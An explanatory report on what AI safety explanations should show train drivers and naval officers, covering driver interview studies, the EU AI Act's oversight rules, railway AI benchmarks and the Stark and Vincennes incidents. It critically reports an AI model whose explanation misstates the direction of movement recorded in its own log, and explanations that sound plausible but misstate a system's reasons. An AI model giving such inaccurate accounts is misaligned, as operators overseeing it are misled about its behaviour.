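# What AI safety explanations should show to operators in safety-critical work

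## What operators judge and what an explanation can show

An AI safety explanation is information about why an AI system classified a situation as dangerous, or why it took or proposes an action. Designers build many such explanations for safety-critical operators, people whose decision to act, intervene or hold back can prevent or cause serious harm. These operators include train drivers, naval officers, safety drivers in self-driving cars under test, and people who approve the actions of software agents (AI programs that carry out computer tasks on their own).

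When a train enters a station, its camera system may correctly classify several objects on the platform as people, with high certainty. This is little help to the driver, who already expects people on the platform and needs to know whether one of them may step onto the track. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, use this example to criticise research on automatic train operation for concentrating on detecting and naming obstacles. A waiting passenger and a person about to enter the danger zone belong to the same object class, so better naming will not separate them. The driver cannot wait to see who steps onto the track, because trains need long distances to brake, and braking for everybody near the edge would bring the railway to a standstill.

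An explanation can help an operator make two judgements. The first is whether the situation is dangerous, for example whether a man at the platform edge is about to jump down or is looking to see if the train is coming. The second is whether the AI system is itself behaving dangerously or making a mistake, such as raising the alarm because of a shadow or missing a child behind a pillar. These questions need separate answers because a system can be right about the danger for a reason that will fail at the next station. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert report written mainly with military operations in mind, treats awareness of the AI system as a separate requirement for oversight. The operator has to know the system's status, what information it holds, and how well it is performing and is likely to perform. The second judgement matters more for someone supervising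 a self-driving car or a software agent, because the machine's own action may cause the harm.

### Cues, inferences and context

A cue is a piece of information that a person uses to judge danger, such as a distance, a posture or a radar signal. An inference is the step from cues to something the person cannot observe directly. Behaviour is what a person or machine observably does, as when the man on the platform walks, stops or leans forward. An inferred intention is a conclusion about what he is trying to do. Context is the set of circumstances that change what a cue means, such as place, time, weather, timetable and rules. A step towards the edge suggests more danger when an express is about to pass through than when the train is due to stop and the man wants to board.

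One cue can also change the meaning of another. Müller and Schmidt report from earlier interview research that train drivers may regard a vehicle standing on a level crossing as less dangerous than one further away that is approaching fast. The standing vehicle will have left by the time the train arrives, when the approaching one may be on the crossing. Drivers also use cues that don't come from the obstacle itself, such as railway detonators, small charges that go off under the wheels as a warning and lead drivers to expect workers further down the line. They also reason about the mental states of people near the track.

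The difference between behaviour and intention matters in display design. A camera can show that a man is moving towards the edge at walking pace, but not that he wants to cross. A screen that reads "person intends to cross" therefore presents an inference as an observation, and the driver cannot check it unless the screen also shows the cues behind it.

### Situation awareness and expert recognition

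Psychologists' standard account of how people keep track of changing situations comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and human-factors researcher. She defined situation awareness at three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. On the platform, level 1 is noticing a man beyond the yellow line, level 2 is understanding that he is not behaving like a waiting passenger, and level 3 is anticipating that he may be on the track when the train arrives. An object detector supports only level 1, so the driver has to do the rest. A meta-analysis by Endsley, cited by the National Academies, found 47 studies across a variety of fields in which situation awareness predicted performance.

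Situation awareness is hard to measure. People can rate their own awareness, but they do not know what they have missed, and a good or bad outcome affects their rating afterwards. Endsley's alternative, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests knowledge directly. The researcher stops a simulation at a random moment, so that participants cannot prepare their answers, and questions them about the situation. For the platform scene, the questions might be how many people stood beyond the yellow line, which of them was acting unusually, and where that person would be in five seconds. The researcher scores the answers against what was true in the simulation. A short method guide, *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, explains that the simulation is stopped for questioning because people who report afterwards forget, reconstruct and over-generalise.

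*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, identified 38 different measurement tools and found limited evidence for most of them. SAGAT and similar questioning methods had the most evidence of validity, though the review noted concerns about usability. SAGAT requires freezing the task to question the operator, which isn't possible on a real train. Its score also measures what a person knows at one moment, not whether they brake in time.

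Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making describes how experienced people use this knowledge under time pressure. Klein, a psychologist, developed it from interviews with fire commanders, who seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, which gave them an idea of which cues mattered, what to expect next and what usually works. If there was time, they imagined carrying out the first plausible action and adjusted it where it seemed likely to fail. On this model, an experienced driver approaching the platform would match the scene against hundreds of earlier arrivals and notice that something was off before working out what it was.

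Experts who work by recognition cannot always say how they reached a judgement. This is a serious problem for explanation design, because the usual way to find out which cues matter is to ask experts, and their answers show only which cues they mention. Researchers can test whether a cue affects experts' judgement by changing it and leaving everything else the same. Finding out whether the cue predicts harm requires records of what happened afterwards, and finding out whether displaying it helps requires an experiment with the display. For example, a driver might sincerely cite a man's dark clothing but have reacted to his gait, and a screen that pointed out either cue might not help the driver.

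### Kinds of explanation

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separates local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern a model as a whole. Operators mostly need local ones. Among local methods, the paper distinguishes those that rank the input features by importance from those that present examples.

Highlighting is a feature-ranking method. The system colours the parts of an image that contributed most to its output, so the driver might see a glow around one man's legs and the platform edge. The glow shows where the important pixels are, but not what about the legs was important.

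With example images, the system shows the live view next to a few pictures that the model treats as similar, perhaps of people leaning out over a platform edge. The driver has to work out what the pictures have in common, which could be the leaning, the edge or the wet paving.

Concept labels name the common element, such as "beyond the yellow line" or "facing away from the train", so the driver doesn't have to guess it. Researchers call an explanation concept-based when it presents a system's decision in human categories, through either labels like these or example images. But labels are limited to the vocabulary that the designers supplied. If that vocabulary has no word for stumbling, the system will give a stumbling man some other label or none.

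An evidence list gives the cues for and against a verdict. In the platform example, it might list the man's movement towards the edge as evidence of danger and the train's scheduled stop as evidence against it. A driver can compare the list with the view through the windscreen and notice if an item is wrong or missing.

A system can explain an action by stating its purpose. If the train slows, the screen might read "braking to be able to stop before the man at the edge". The driver can then judge whether that aim makes sense in the situation, but the message alone does not show that the man is in danger.

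Layered displays combine several kinds of information, often following Endsley's three levels. The first layer would show the people the system has detected and its current action, the second its reasons for singling out one of them, and the third that person's predicted path and how uncertain the prediction is. The aim is transparency, the extent to which an interface shows what a system perceives, how it reasons and what it plans. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that added such layers one at a time to an advisory agent's display. Adding the agent's reasoning raised participants' correct use of its advice by 11% and their correct rejection of bad advice by 12%. Adding uncertainty mainly helped them catch the agent's mistakes, raising correct rejection by a further 14% but correct use by only a further 2%. Other studies have had less clear results,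 and the Academies' committee found that the information displayed varied too much between studies to say yet which kind is most valuable in real time.

Timing limits all of these designs. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which helps a person understand events as they unfold, from explanation in a narrower sense, which looks back at the reasons for an output. The committee thinks a person under time pressure will decide mainly from the live display, while explanations will mostly help on later occasions by improving the person's mental model of how the system behaves and why. Some researchers argue instead that operators in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate an AI system at all while it runs, so their understanding has to come from training and briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. This disagreement matters for the driver, who may have a few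 seconds to look at a screen and needs that time for other tasks too.

### Faithfulness and over-reliance

A faithful explanation describes what determined the system's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a system that monitors a station platform raises an alarm with the label "leaning over the edge", and a man is indeed leaning over it. If the alarm would have sounded without him, because the model had learned to associate that station's background with danger, the label correctly describes the man but not why the alarm sounded. The background is an irrelevant feature, meaning a property the model relies on even though it has no bearing on the danger.

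Plausible explanations are easy to produce. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road, and lists explanations that a car might give after such a collision. The car might say that it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle, that it was keeping to its lane because of an approaching exit, that it took the person to be giving way, or that it assumed it had the right of way and that the person knew this. Each explanation would satisfy many listeners. However, the investigators' preliminary findings, which the paper reports in a note, were that the system had detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but emergency braking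 was not enabled. Dazeley and colleagues therefore want explanations to be verifiable, so that others can check whether they obscure the true reasons.

Faithfulness matters more when the operator is judging the system than when they are judging the situation. A label that draws the driver's attention to a leaning man can help the driver assess the platform even if the model never used the lean. But the same label harms the driver's judgement of the system, because it suggests that the alarm responds to posture, and the driver will expect it to work at a station where it does not. McDermid and colleagues warn more generally that presenting interpretations as more rigorous and complete than they are contributes to unjustified trust.

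People who trust a system too much may over-rely on it, following its advice when the available evidence should have led them to reject it. A train driver over-relies on a screen that shows no danger if the driver keeps up speed while a man is visibly climbing down from the platform. The opposite failure, ignoring correct warnings, is also dangerous. Evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce these failures by letting people check the advice. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased trust at the risk of over-reliance, even when they contained no meaningful new information. This may be partly because people trust familiar language. An explanation in a profession's own terms gains credibility from those terms, whatever its content, which should worry anyone who plans to translate a model's output into the words train drivers use.

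A study can therefore detect over-reliance only if the system is sometimes wrong and the researchers record what people do in those cases. Ratings of trust or satisfaction will not reveal it. An experiment in which the advice is always correct will not reveal it either, because participants who accept all the advice get the best scores.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (current wording in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer, *Article 14*). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of "automation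 bias", the article's term for a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system automatically. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of writing this psychological concept into the statute.

The article does not specify which features an interface should show. Its only guidance on interpretation is a reference to "the interpretation tools and methods available", so a provider could offer highlights, an evidence list or something else. It does not rank a person's posture above their position or require inferred intentions.

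Article 14 does not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The regulation lists delays in preparing technical standards among the reasons for its changes.

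For several kinds of transport, Article 14 will not apply directly even after the later date. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems related to products covered by the EU legislation listed in Section B of *Annex I*, which includes laws on rail interoperability, marine equipment and motor vehicles. The European Commission's *Article 106* text instead requires lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when they adopt certain further rules for railways. The driver approaching the platform will benefit from Article 14 only as far as those rules adopt its requirements.

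## Train drivers judging the risk of a collision

Train drivers encounter people near the track far more often than they hit them. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, surveyed 68 drivers in Serbia about the dangerous events in their careers. Three quarters had hit a person at least once, and nearly all had narrowly missed one. Together they reported 53 collisions with people, including suicides, and about 255 near misses. A driver often has to judge whether the train will hit someone while it is still a kilometre or two away. Braking for everyone would hold up traffic and could be dangerous, because emergency braking can derail a train.

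### Earlier research on drivers' cues

Many experiments with train drivers measure only whether they notice something and how quickly. In *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (2025), for example, Cogan and Bosch had 43 drivers react to stationary objects of different sizes and contrasts in a simulator. Such results give the makers of automatic trains a human standard to match, but they do not show how drivers decide that an object they have noticed is harmless.

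In *Technology Implications of a Cognitive Task Analysis for Locomotive Engineers*, Roth and Multer (2009) studied American drivers at seven sites through interviews and observation, including rides in the cab. The drivers said they focus mostly on what is likely to happen next. They have to think ahead because a coal train travelling at 40 miles per hour can need two miles to stop, and a passenger train can need a mile or more. Where a curve hides a level crossing, drivers have to sound the whistle before they can see the crossing or anyone there can see them.

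Roth and Multer also found that drivers keep track of where other trains and track workers are, what they are doing and what they intend to do. Drivers get much of this information by overhearing radio messages meant for other people, which a camera on the train could not pick up. In one case, a dispatcher had wrongly told a driver that his track was protected. The driver then overheard the dispatcher giving another train permission to cross it, and called in time to prevent a possible collision.

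Other studies describe how drivers interpret the people they see. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (Karvonen et al., 2011) lists anticipating and interpreting events around the train among metro drivers' less visible tasks. The drivers paid special attention to children and people who seemed drunk. *The eyes and ears of the railway* (Fisher and Chung, 2025) reports interviews with drivers and managers in Britain. One driver recalled a distressed woman on a platform late at night. A member of the platform staff said she was threatening to jump in front of the train when it moved, and the driver kept it where it was.

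Rosić and colleagues concluded that drivers judge moving obstacles by their distance, position, movement and other characteristics, including a person's body language. They added that none of these cues always means the same thing. Drivers may give only a warning signal to a track worker in the train's path, even at short range, because they know that workers are trained and fit enough to step aside. For a small child, they start braking from far away. Nobody had systematically collected the inferences behind such examples, so Müller and Schmidt set out to do so.

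### An interview study with still images

Müller and Schmidt first talked to six drivers about their own collisions and near misses. The drivers' guesses about other people's intentions came up more than the two psychologists had expected from earlier research. For the main study, they interviewed 33 male German drivers with 1 to 45 years in the job, almost 20 on average. Some drove freight trains, others regional or long-distance passenger trains. The work was part of an explainable AI project that aims to improve the safety evaluation of railway AI, according to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023).

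Each driver looked at 15 still images of the view from a train. Eight showed people as the potential obstacle, four showed objects, and three showed both people and objects or animals. The scenes ranged from an ordinary suburban platform to a birch lying across the line. For each image, the interviewer asked how dangerous the situation was, why, what would make it less dangerous, what would make it more dangerous, and how ambiguous it was.

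Müller and Schmidt used still images to get round experts' difficulty in explaining judgements that they make by recognition. A driver watching a video would see that a man was walking away from the track, take this for granted, and perhaps never mention it. A still image doesn't show movement, so a driver who needs that information has to ask for it. The questions about changes to the scene also invited drivers to name cues that were absent. The method seems to have worked, as drivers repeatedly explained which information about movement they would need. However, some cues may not have occurred to them without movement as a prompt.

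The drivers rated danger from 1 to 10, but Müller and Schmidt used these ratings only for rough comparison. A still image does not show the train's speed, and the same scene could deserve almost any rating depending on the speed a driver assumed. The main data were the drivers' explanations. The researchers marked every statement relevant to risk, including hypothetical ones (for example, that a person could be wearing headphones), and sorted the statements into categories. They counted 11,741 statements, an average of 23.7 per driver and image. Some drivers said far more than others, but the number of statements was unrelated to their years of experience.

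### What the drivers talked about

The table shows how the statements were distributed. All percentages are shares of the total, including those for the six categories within "people".

| Subject | Share of all statements | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| People, all categories | 39.8% | |
| People: identity | 9.6% | child, track worker, number of people |
| People: mental states | 7.1% | cannot hear the train, intends to cross |
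| People: location | 6.9% | behind the safety line, close to the tracks |
| People: movement | 5.9% | walking away from the tracks |
| People: action | 5.2% | waiting for a train, breaking a rule |
| People: physical features | 4.9% | safety vest, back turned to the train |
| Objects and animals | 18.5% | type, size, position |
| Train operation | 13.6% | speed, braking, signals |
| Infrastructure | 9.9% | station or open line, curves, foliage |
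| Environment | 7.4% | light, visibility, weather |
| Safety measures | 7.2% | barriers, fences, announcements |
| Consequences of a collision | 3.4% | damage to the train, harm to passengers |
| Overall impression | 0.3% | general mood of the scene |

Identity was the largest category of drivers' statements about people, at about a quarter, though movement and action together made up a larger share. More than two thirds of the statements concerned who people were, where they were, how they moved or what they looked like, all of which a camera can in principle record. Drivers drew conclusions from these observations. For example, when a person's back was turned to the train, drivers concluded that the person had probably not noticed it.

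Drivers talked about what people might be thinking roughly as often as about where those people were. Müller and Schmidt stress that mental states came second only to identity, but the lead over location was just 0.2 percentage points, and a slightly different set of images could have reversed it. Lay people who rated a person detector for trains, by contrast, relied heavily on position.

Drivers made almost as many statements about context as about people, counting train operation, infrastructure, environment, safety measures and overall impressions as context. The abstract of Müller and Schmidt's peer-reviewed version, published in September 2025, gives context more prominence than their 2024 preprint did. Drivers also knew things about a place that an image cannot show. Several said that on their own route they would know the history of a tree leaning towards the line, and would not worry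 if it had leaned that way for months. Another expected people to cross near a certain lake in summer.

Drivers had less to interpret when the obstacle was an object rather than a person. They mostly wanted to know what the object was, and then how big or heavy it might be. They also discussed the consequences of a collision, which they rarely did when the obstacle was a person. Müller and Schmidt suggest that drivers may find collisions with people too distressing to dwell on, or that the outcome is not in doubt, because such a collision almost always kills the person and almost never harms the train. An explanation of an alarm about a fallen tree could therefore usefully include the tree's size. When the alarm is about a person, the driver already knows how serious a collision would be and needs help judging how likely it is.

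### Track workers and the public

The mental states that drivers considered depended on who was in the picture. When people wore safety vests, drivers talked about the workers' knowledge, such as whether they were aware of the train, and seldom speculated about their emotions or intentions. When the picture showed ordinary members of the public, drivers talked less about knowledge and more about whether a person was in control of himself and what he meant to do.

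The vest itself seems to have prompted this change, since drivers also reasoned about the knowledge of a photographer shown wearing one. The inference is sensible on average because most people in vests near a railway have had training, but an untrained person can easily put one on. Drivers did not treat the vest as a guarantee. Some thought that a worker who wore his vest incorrectly might not take safety very seriously, and that a worker with a motor scythe might not hear the train. Drivers also pointed out that workers cannot know how the switches are set.

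Workers can resolve some of this uncertainty by signalling to the driver. If a worker raises a hand, the driver knows that the worker will keep clear of the track. Drivers often mentioned such communication when discussing workers, but hardly ever when discussing the public. With passengers, they have to rely on whatever cues they can see, such as a glance towards the train, which many regarded as a strong sign of lower risk.

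A display that describes everyone in the same terms leaves out details that drivers use. The label "Person, one metre from track" omits a worker's raised hand, which would reassure the driver, and the direction of a passenger's gaze, which would help the driver judge the risk. A system that could recognise vests, gestures and gaze would at least give drivers the observations they reason from.

### A hooded person, a pram and two cars

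Three of the scenes show how drivers get from cues to a judgement. The steps below combine comments from different drivers, so any one driver may not have gone through all of them.

In the first scene, one person stands at the end of a platform, wearing a hood and staring towards the tracks. The location alone proves little, because people wait on platforms. One driver said that he would normally know whether a passenger train was due, and that if none was, he would be more inclined to suspect that the person intended suicide. The hood may keep the person from noticing the train. In bright sunshine, it also made some drivers suspect suicidal intentions, whereas summer clothes suggested someone on the way to a lake. Some drivers would have been less worried if more people had been on the platform, reasoning that people do not usually kill themselves in groups.

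Despite these suspicions, the drivers gave the scene an average danger rating of only 2.2 out of 10. The lowest rating, 1.9, went to the suburban platform, the image with the most people. The drivers could explain how a hood might point to a suicide without considering one likely in this case. An explanation that showed their suspicions but not how unlikely they thought the danger was would misrepresent their reasoning.

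In the second scene, a pram stands on the tracks in a shunting yard, and no person is visible. A detector that recognised the pram would have identified everything in the picture, but the main threat the drivers described was a person outside it. They inferred that somebody had brought the pram there, was probably nearby, and would run onto the track to save it. "Where there's a pram, there's a mother," one driver said, and he expected her to come faster, and in greater distress, as his locomotive approached. The pram drew more statements about intentions than any other image. Its average rating was 8.0, almost the same as the fallen birch's 8.1.

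The third scene is a level crossing without barriers, with one car on the tracks and another approaching. Several drivers worried only about the second car, as in the level-crossing example from earlier research by Rosić and colleagues. However, Rosić and colleagues specified that the first vehicle was leaving the crossing and that the train was not very close.

A car some distance from the crossing can be at greater risk of a collision than one already on it. In an example with invented numbers, a train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour is 900 metres from the crossing and will arrive in about 32 seconds. A car that is already driving off the crossing will be clear in perhaps 3 seconds. Another car, 300 metres from the crossing and moving at 36 kilometres per hour, will get there after 30 seconds and be on the track when the train arrives.

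However, timing does not fully explain what Müller and Schmidt's train drivers said. The second car was only several metres from the track, so if it kept moving, it too would normally be across within seconds. The train drivers' concern makes more sense if the train was already close or if the car might stop on the crossing. The still image left both possibilities open, and to rule out the second, a train driver would have to guess what the car's driver was about to do.

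### Whether rules can capture danger

Müller and Schmidt conclude from such cases that "all simple rules fail". The cars contradict the rule that an obstacle on the track is more dangerous than one beside it. The pram contradicts the rule that a scene without people is safer, and the crowded platform contradicts the rule that more people mean more danger. They also include an image of a small yellow object on a rail. The object should not matter if small objects are harmless, but some drivers took it for a brake shoe that could derail the train, and one thought it might be a detonator warning of a broken-down train ahead.

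Müller and Schmidt argue that no combination of rules fixed in advance will cover every relevant case. When they add exceptions to the rule about the person on the platform, they find that the list soon becomes absurd: he is less dangerous than a group unless no train is due to stop, unless he is standing at the very end, unless he is wearing a hood in the sun, and so on.

The three scenes support this argument to different degrees. A rule based on position fails in the car scene, but most of the scene can be handled by a rule that predicts when the car and the train will each occupy the crossing and raises the alarm if the times overlap. An engineer could deal with the pram by programming the system to expect an adult nearby, which would be easy to add but would be one more exception in a long list. The hooded person is the hardest case, because the same clothing has different meanings depending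 on the weather, the timetable and who the person is with, and even with all of this information the drivers could only form a suspicion.

Müller and Schmidt show that simple rules disagree with what drivers say, but not that the rules predict collisions badly. The drivers sometimes disagreed with one another about what a cue meant, so they cannot all have been right. A simple rule might predict collisions better than they do in some kinds of scene, but the study had no records of real encounters to test this.

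Drivers also use something close to a rule when deciding what to do. According to Rosić and colleagues, they usually sound the horn at a person near the line, slow down if the person keeps moving towards the track, and stop if necessary. The driver does not need to know the person's intentions in advance, because the reaction to the horn provides new evidence. Drivers still have to rely on judgement when the braking distance leaves no time to wait for a reaction. But Müller and Schmidt did not ask what drivers would do, and they left remarks about whistling or braking out of their coding. Their interviews may therefore make the job seem to depend more on guessing people's intentions than it does in the cab, where a driver can sometimes sound the horn and see how the person reacts.

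Roth and Multer describe how train drivers handle a rail bent by heat, where the usual rule of slowing down first is risky. Heavy braking on the damaged section may weaken it further, but gentle braking means crossing it at higher speed. Experienced drivers therefore brake hard before they reach the section and ease off as they get close. This technique could itself be taught as a rule, so expertise is compatible with rules, and experienced drivers add the knowledge of when the standard rule does not apply.

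This suggests that an explanation is safer when it shows a rule together with the facts it leaves out. The message "danger: person near edge" omits the condition that decided one driver's judgement. Adding that condition, as in "Person near edge, no train due to stop here", gives the driver a chance to weigh the alarm. Müller and Schmidt did not test any displays, so it is unknown whether drivers would judge better with the longer message.

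### Limits of the interviews

The percentages depend heavily on the images. Pictures with fewer people would have led to fewer statements about people, and showing different people would have changed what was said. A designer who treated the table as a ranking of cues, and gave each cue screen space in proportion to its percentage, would be basing the layout on the researchers' choice of images.

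How often drivers mention a cue does not show how relevant it is either, as Müller and Schmidt point out. A driver may mention a person's location only to make clear which person he means. He may also mention a cue because he can easily imagine it being different. For example, it is easier to imagine a person being gone than a bridge. Conversely, most drivers chose not to mention speed or visibility for every image, probably because these matter everywhere. Müller and Schmidt recommend asking drivers directly how relevant each cue is, much as naval researchers had officers rank the cues they use to judge aircraft.

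Even a ranking would include only the cues that drivers mention, and they may not have time to look for some of these at full speed or at the end of a tiring shift. The questions also prompted some of the answers. When a driver said that a person could walk towards the tracks, he may have been predicting it or just answering the interviewer's question about what would make the scene worse. The study therefore shows that drivers regularly made inferences, and what kinds they made, but not how often they made them.

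The study also did not compare drivers with people who do not drive trains. Everybody guesses at other people's thoughts, and Müller and Schmidt ask whether their finding is trivial. They answer, reasonably, that the study shows which inferences drivers make in which situations. But it does not show that the inferences reflect professional skill. Some probably do, such as those based on timetables and detonators, while suspicion of a hooded stranger may just be common prejudice.

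Whether the cues predict harm is largely unknown. Müller and Schmidt cite accident research in which some of them do, including the time of day, the weather, alcohol use and what people were doing before the collision. No such evidence exists for most inferred mental states. Nobody knows how many people who wear hoods in the sun at the end of a platform are in danger, and the number may be tiny. A system that highlighted hoods because drivers mention them could produce many false alarms and lead drivers to trust a doubtful inference because it came from a machine.

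### Railway AI since the interviews

In 2024, Müller and Schmidt criticized railway AI research for stopping at naming obstacles. They also doubted that training could take systems much further. Images do not show that a hiking path runs nearby or that a hood restricts a person's view. Drivers know such things from everyday experience that AI systems lack.

Müller and Schmidt's criticism is now out of date as a description of research. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can reason about footage from a train's camera, using 20,000 questions about single images and 1,168 about short video clips. One task is to tell harmless movement, such as passengers on a platform, from people entering the tracks, the distinction that Müller and Schmidt found missing. A model has to state in turn what it perceives, what it infers and what the train should do before giving its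 final answer.

Zhang and colleagues also built a system for the task. A small, fast detector finds people and objects and follows them from frame to frame. A second component turns their changing positions into a written log of what is moving and in which direction. A large model that handles both images and text then takes the log and selected frames and produces the staged answer. With Qwen3-VL, one of the large models tested, the complete system scored 68.1 for risk assessment on the video questions, compared with 63.8 for Qwen3-VL alone. Without the log, the score fell to 56.5. This large drop is consistent with the drivers' repeated requests for information about movement.

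The system can also handle some objects that are not on its detector's fixed list of names. In one example, the detector missed a bicycle lying across a rail and reported no objects. An automatic warning instructed the large model not to rely on that report and to examine the images itself, and the model found the bicycle. The fixed list therefore limits this system less than it limited earlier systems that could only detect objects.

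The evidence has weaknesses that matter most when these answers are used as explanations. An AI model, instructed to act as a senior railway expert, wrote the questions and the reference answers. The researchers checked all the video items and a sample of 1,000 image items, of which more than 95% passed. A second model from the same Qwen family graded the reasoning. The best-scoring large model also belonged to that family, so a shared style may have helped it. The scores measure agreement with the corrected reference answers, and no train driver used the output to judge anything. However, the large models tested were small by current standards, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, so their scores do not show what the strongest models can do.

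One of the published examples shows that a staged answer is not necessarily faithful. The question is how pedestrians are moving across the tracks. The log lines printed with the example record a person moving left, but the model's answer cites the log as confirmation of consistent movement to the right. A sentence later, it describes the people as moving away from the camera. Its recommendation to brake may still be correct, since there are people on the tracks, but a driver who relied on the explanation to find them would look for movement in the wrong direction.

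Other recent work goes further in anticipating hazards. *CogRail* (2026) is a benchmark for recognising and predicting intrusions onto the railway. Large general-purpose models struggled with its questions about how a scene would develop in space and time, but further training on railway tasks improved them significantly. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) presents a system for cars that learns to infer hidden hazards from visible signs. If the vehicle ahead brakes, the system infers that something may be blocking the road beyond it and advises slowing down. The drivers reasoned about the pram in the same way, inferring from a visible object that a person might appear. Researchers are now trying to teach machines this kind of inference, but training a system on brake lights does not by itself teach it about prams.

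*Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis* (2026) reports promising results from models that use images and accident records to estimate a level crossing's accident risk over a year. Drivers could use these estimates to learn which crossings have a bad history, as an experienced driver would know from the route, but not to predict whether an approaching car will stop.

Müller and Schmidt's objection about everyday experience is therefore much weaker now, although their point about local context still holds. A model may well have learned in training that a pram usually has a parent nearby. But someone must connect it to the timetable before it can take into account that no train is due to stop at this platform, and platform staff need a way to tell it about the distressed woman.

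Better machine reasoning creates new problems for a driver who stays in the cab. Roth and Multer found that drivers using new train control systems had to watch the cab display closely, at least at first, which left less attention for the view outside. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) predicts that moving from manual to partly automatic driving will turn drivers into supervisors and expose them to boredom and fatigue. It also lists loss of skill and over-reliance among the risks. A driver who rarely has to judge a platform himself may gradually lose the ability to notice when the machine's explanation of it is wrong.

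## Naval officers judging aircraft, and a display of the evidence

Officers defending a warship often have to judge whether an aircraft they cannot see is a threat, using radar readings, radio messages and colleagues' reports. They may have only minutes to decide whether to shoot it down. The US Navy began studying how officers make these decisions after two disasters in the Persian Gulf.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

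On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) write in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that the commander decided not to engage the approaching aircraft because he believed it was no threat. According to Time, two nearby American ships had told the Stark that the plane was bearing down on it.

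On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing at low speed inside a civilian flight corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew believed it was flying as fast as a fighter jet and descending, possibly to attack. Hutchins and colleagues add that five people in the ship's combat information center, each looking at a separate display, said the aircraft was descending, although the ship's recordings later showed it climbing. The displays did not show earlier altitudes, and the team had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. The Navy's investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious tendency to distort the data might have contributed heavily to the mistake.

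A display that only made officers more suspicious might have saved the Stark, but it would have made the Vincennes error more likely. The display had to help officers tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones. Even a display that did this might not have saved the Stark. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the Navy's investigators blamed serious failures of command and concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used the system properly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* regards the Navy's investigation as more authoritative than Congress's because the Navy's investigators cross-examined everyone involved.

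The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which studied such decisions and built a system to support them. The decisions are difficult partly because most readings can be explained in more than one way. Hutchins and colleagues explain that officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. A pilot who ignores radio warnings may be attacking or trying to harass the ship, or may have no radio that can receive them.

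Experienced officers struggled with such cases in a simulator that reproduced the existing displays. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Hutchins and colleagues counted an average of 14 errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment, and the officers took only half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists some of the mistakes behind such figures. Officers confused aircraft with similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later.

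### Which cues officers use

Later studies looked more closely at how officers reach such assessments. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise interviews and experiments with US Navy personnel who had an average of three and a half years' experience in air defence at sea. The research identified 18 cues, but participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them for any one aircraft. Six cues carried the most weight, in this order:

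1. Origin: the country that the aircraft most likely came from.
2. IFF mode: the aircraft's signals in the "identify friend or foe" system, which can mark it as friendly or perhaps neutral.
3. Intelligence report: what the ship has learned from intelligence sources about the aircraft or about activity in the area.
4. Altitude: how high the aircraft is, or whether it is climbing or descending.
5. Proximity to an airlane: how close it is to a known commercial route.
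6. Radar signature: the electronic emissions from the aircraft, which typically show what type of radar it is using.

The researchers calculated these weights from how often and how early participants consulted each cue, so the weights do not measure how well a cue predicts an attack. There is some evidence that the six cues also influence officers' judgements, since participants were likely to change their threat rating if even one of the six conflicted with what they expected.

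Four of the six (origin, IFF mode, intelligence and radar signature) mainly help to identify the aircraft. The other twelve include its speed, course, distance and how close it will pass to the ship. Officers thus seem to judge danger largely by identifying the aircraft, and to look at much of its behaviour afterwards.

An enemy can exploit this. In Rummel (1995), *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, experienced officers who commented on early TADMUS designs warned that the simpler IFF signals were easy to fake. A fighter pilot could also imitate the flight profile of a harmless aircraft, and intelligence was hard to get.

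### How the model reaches a threat rating

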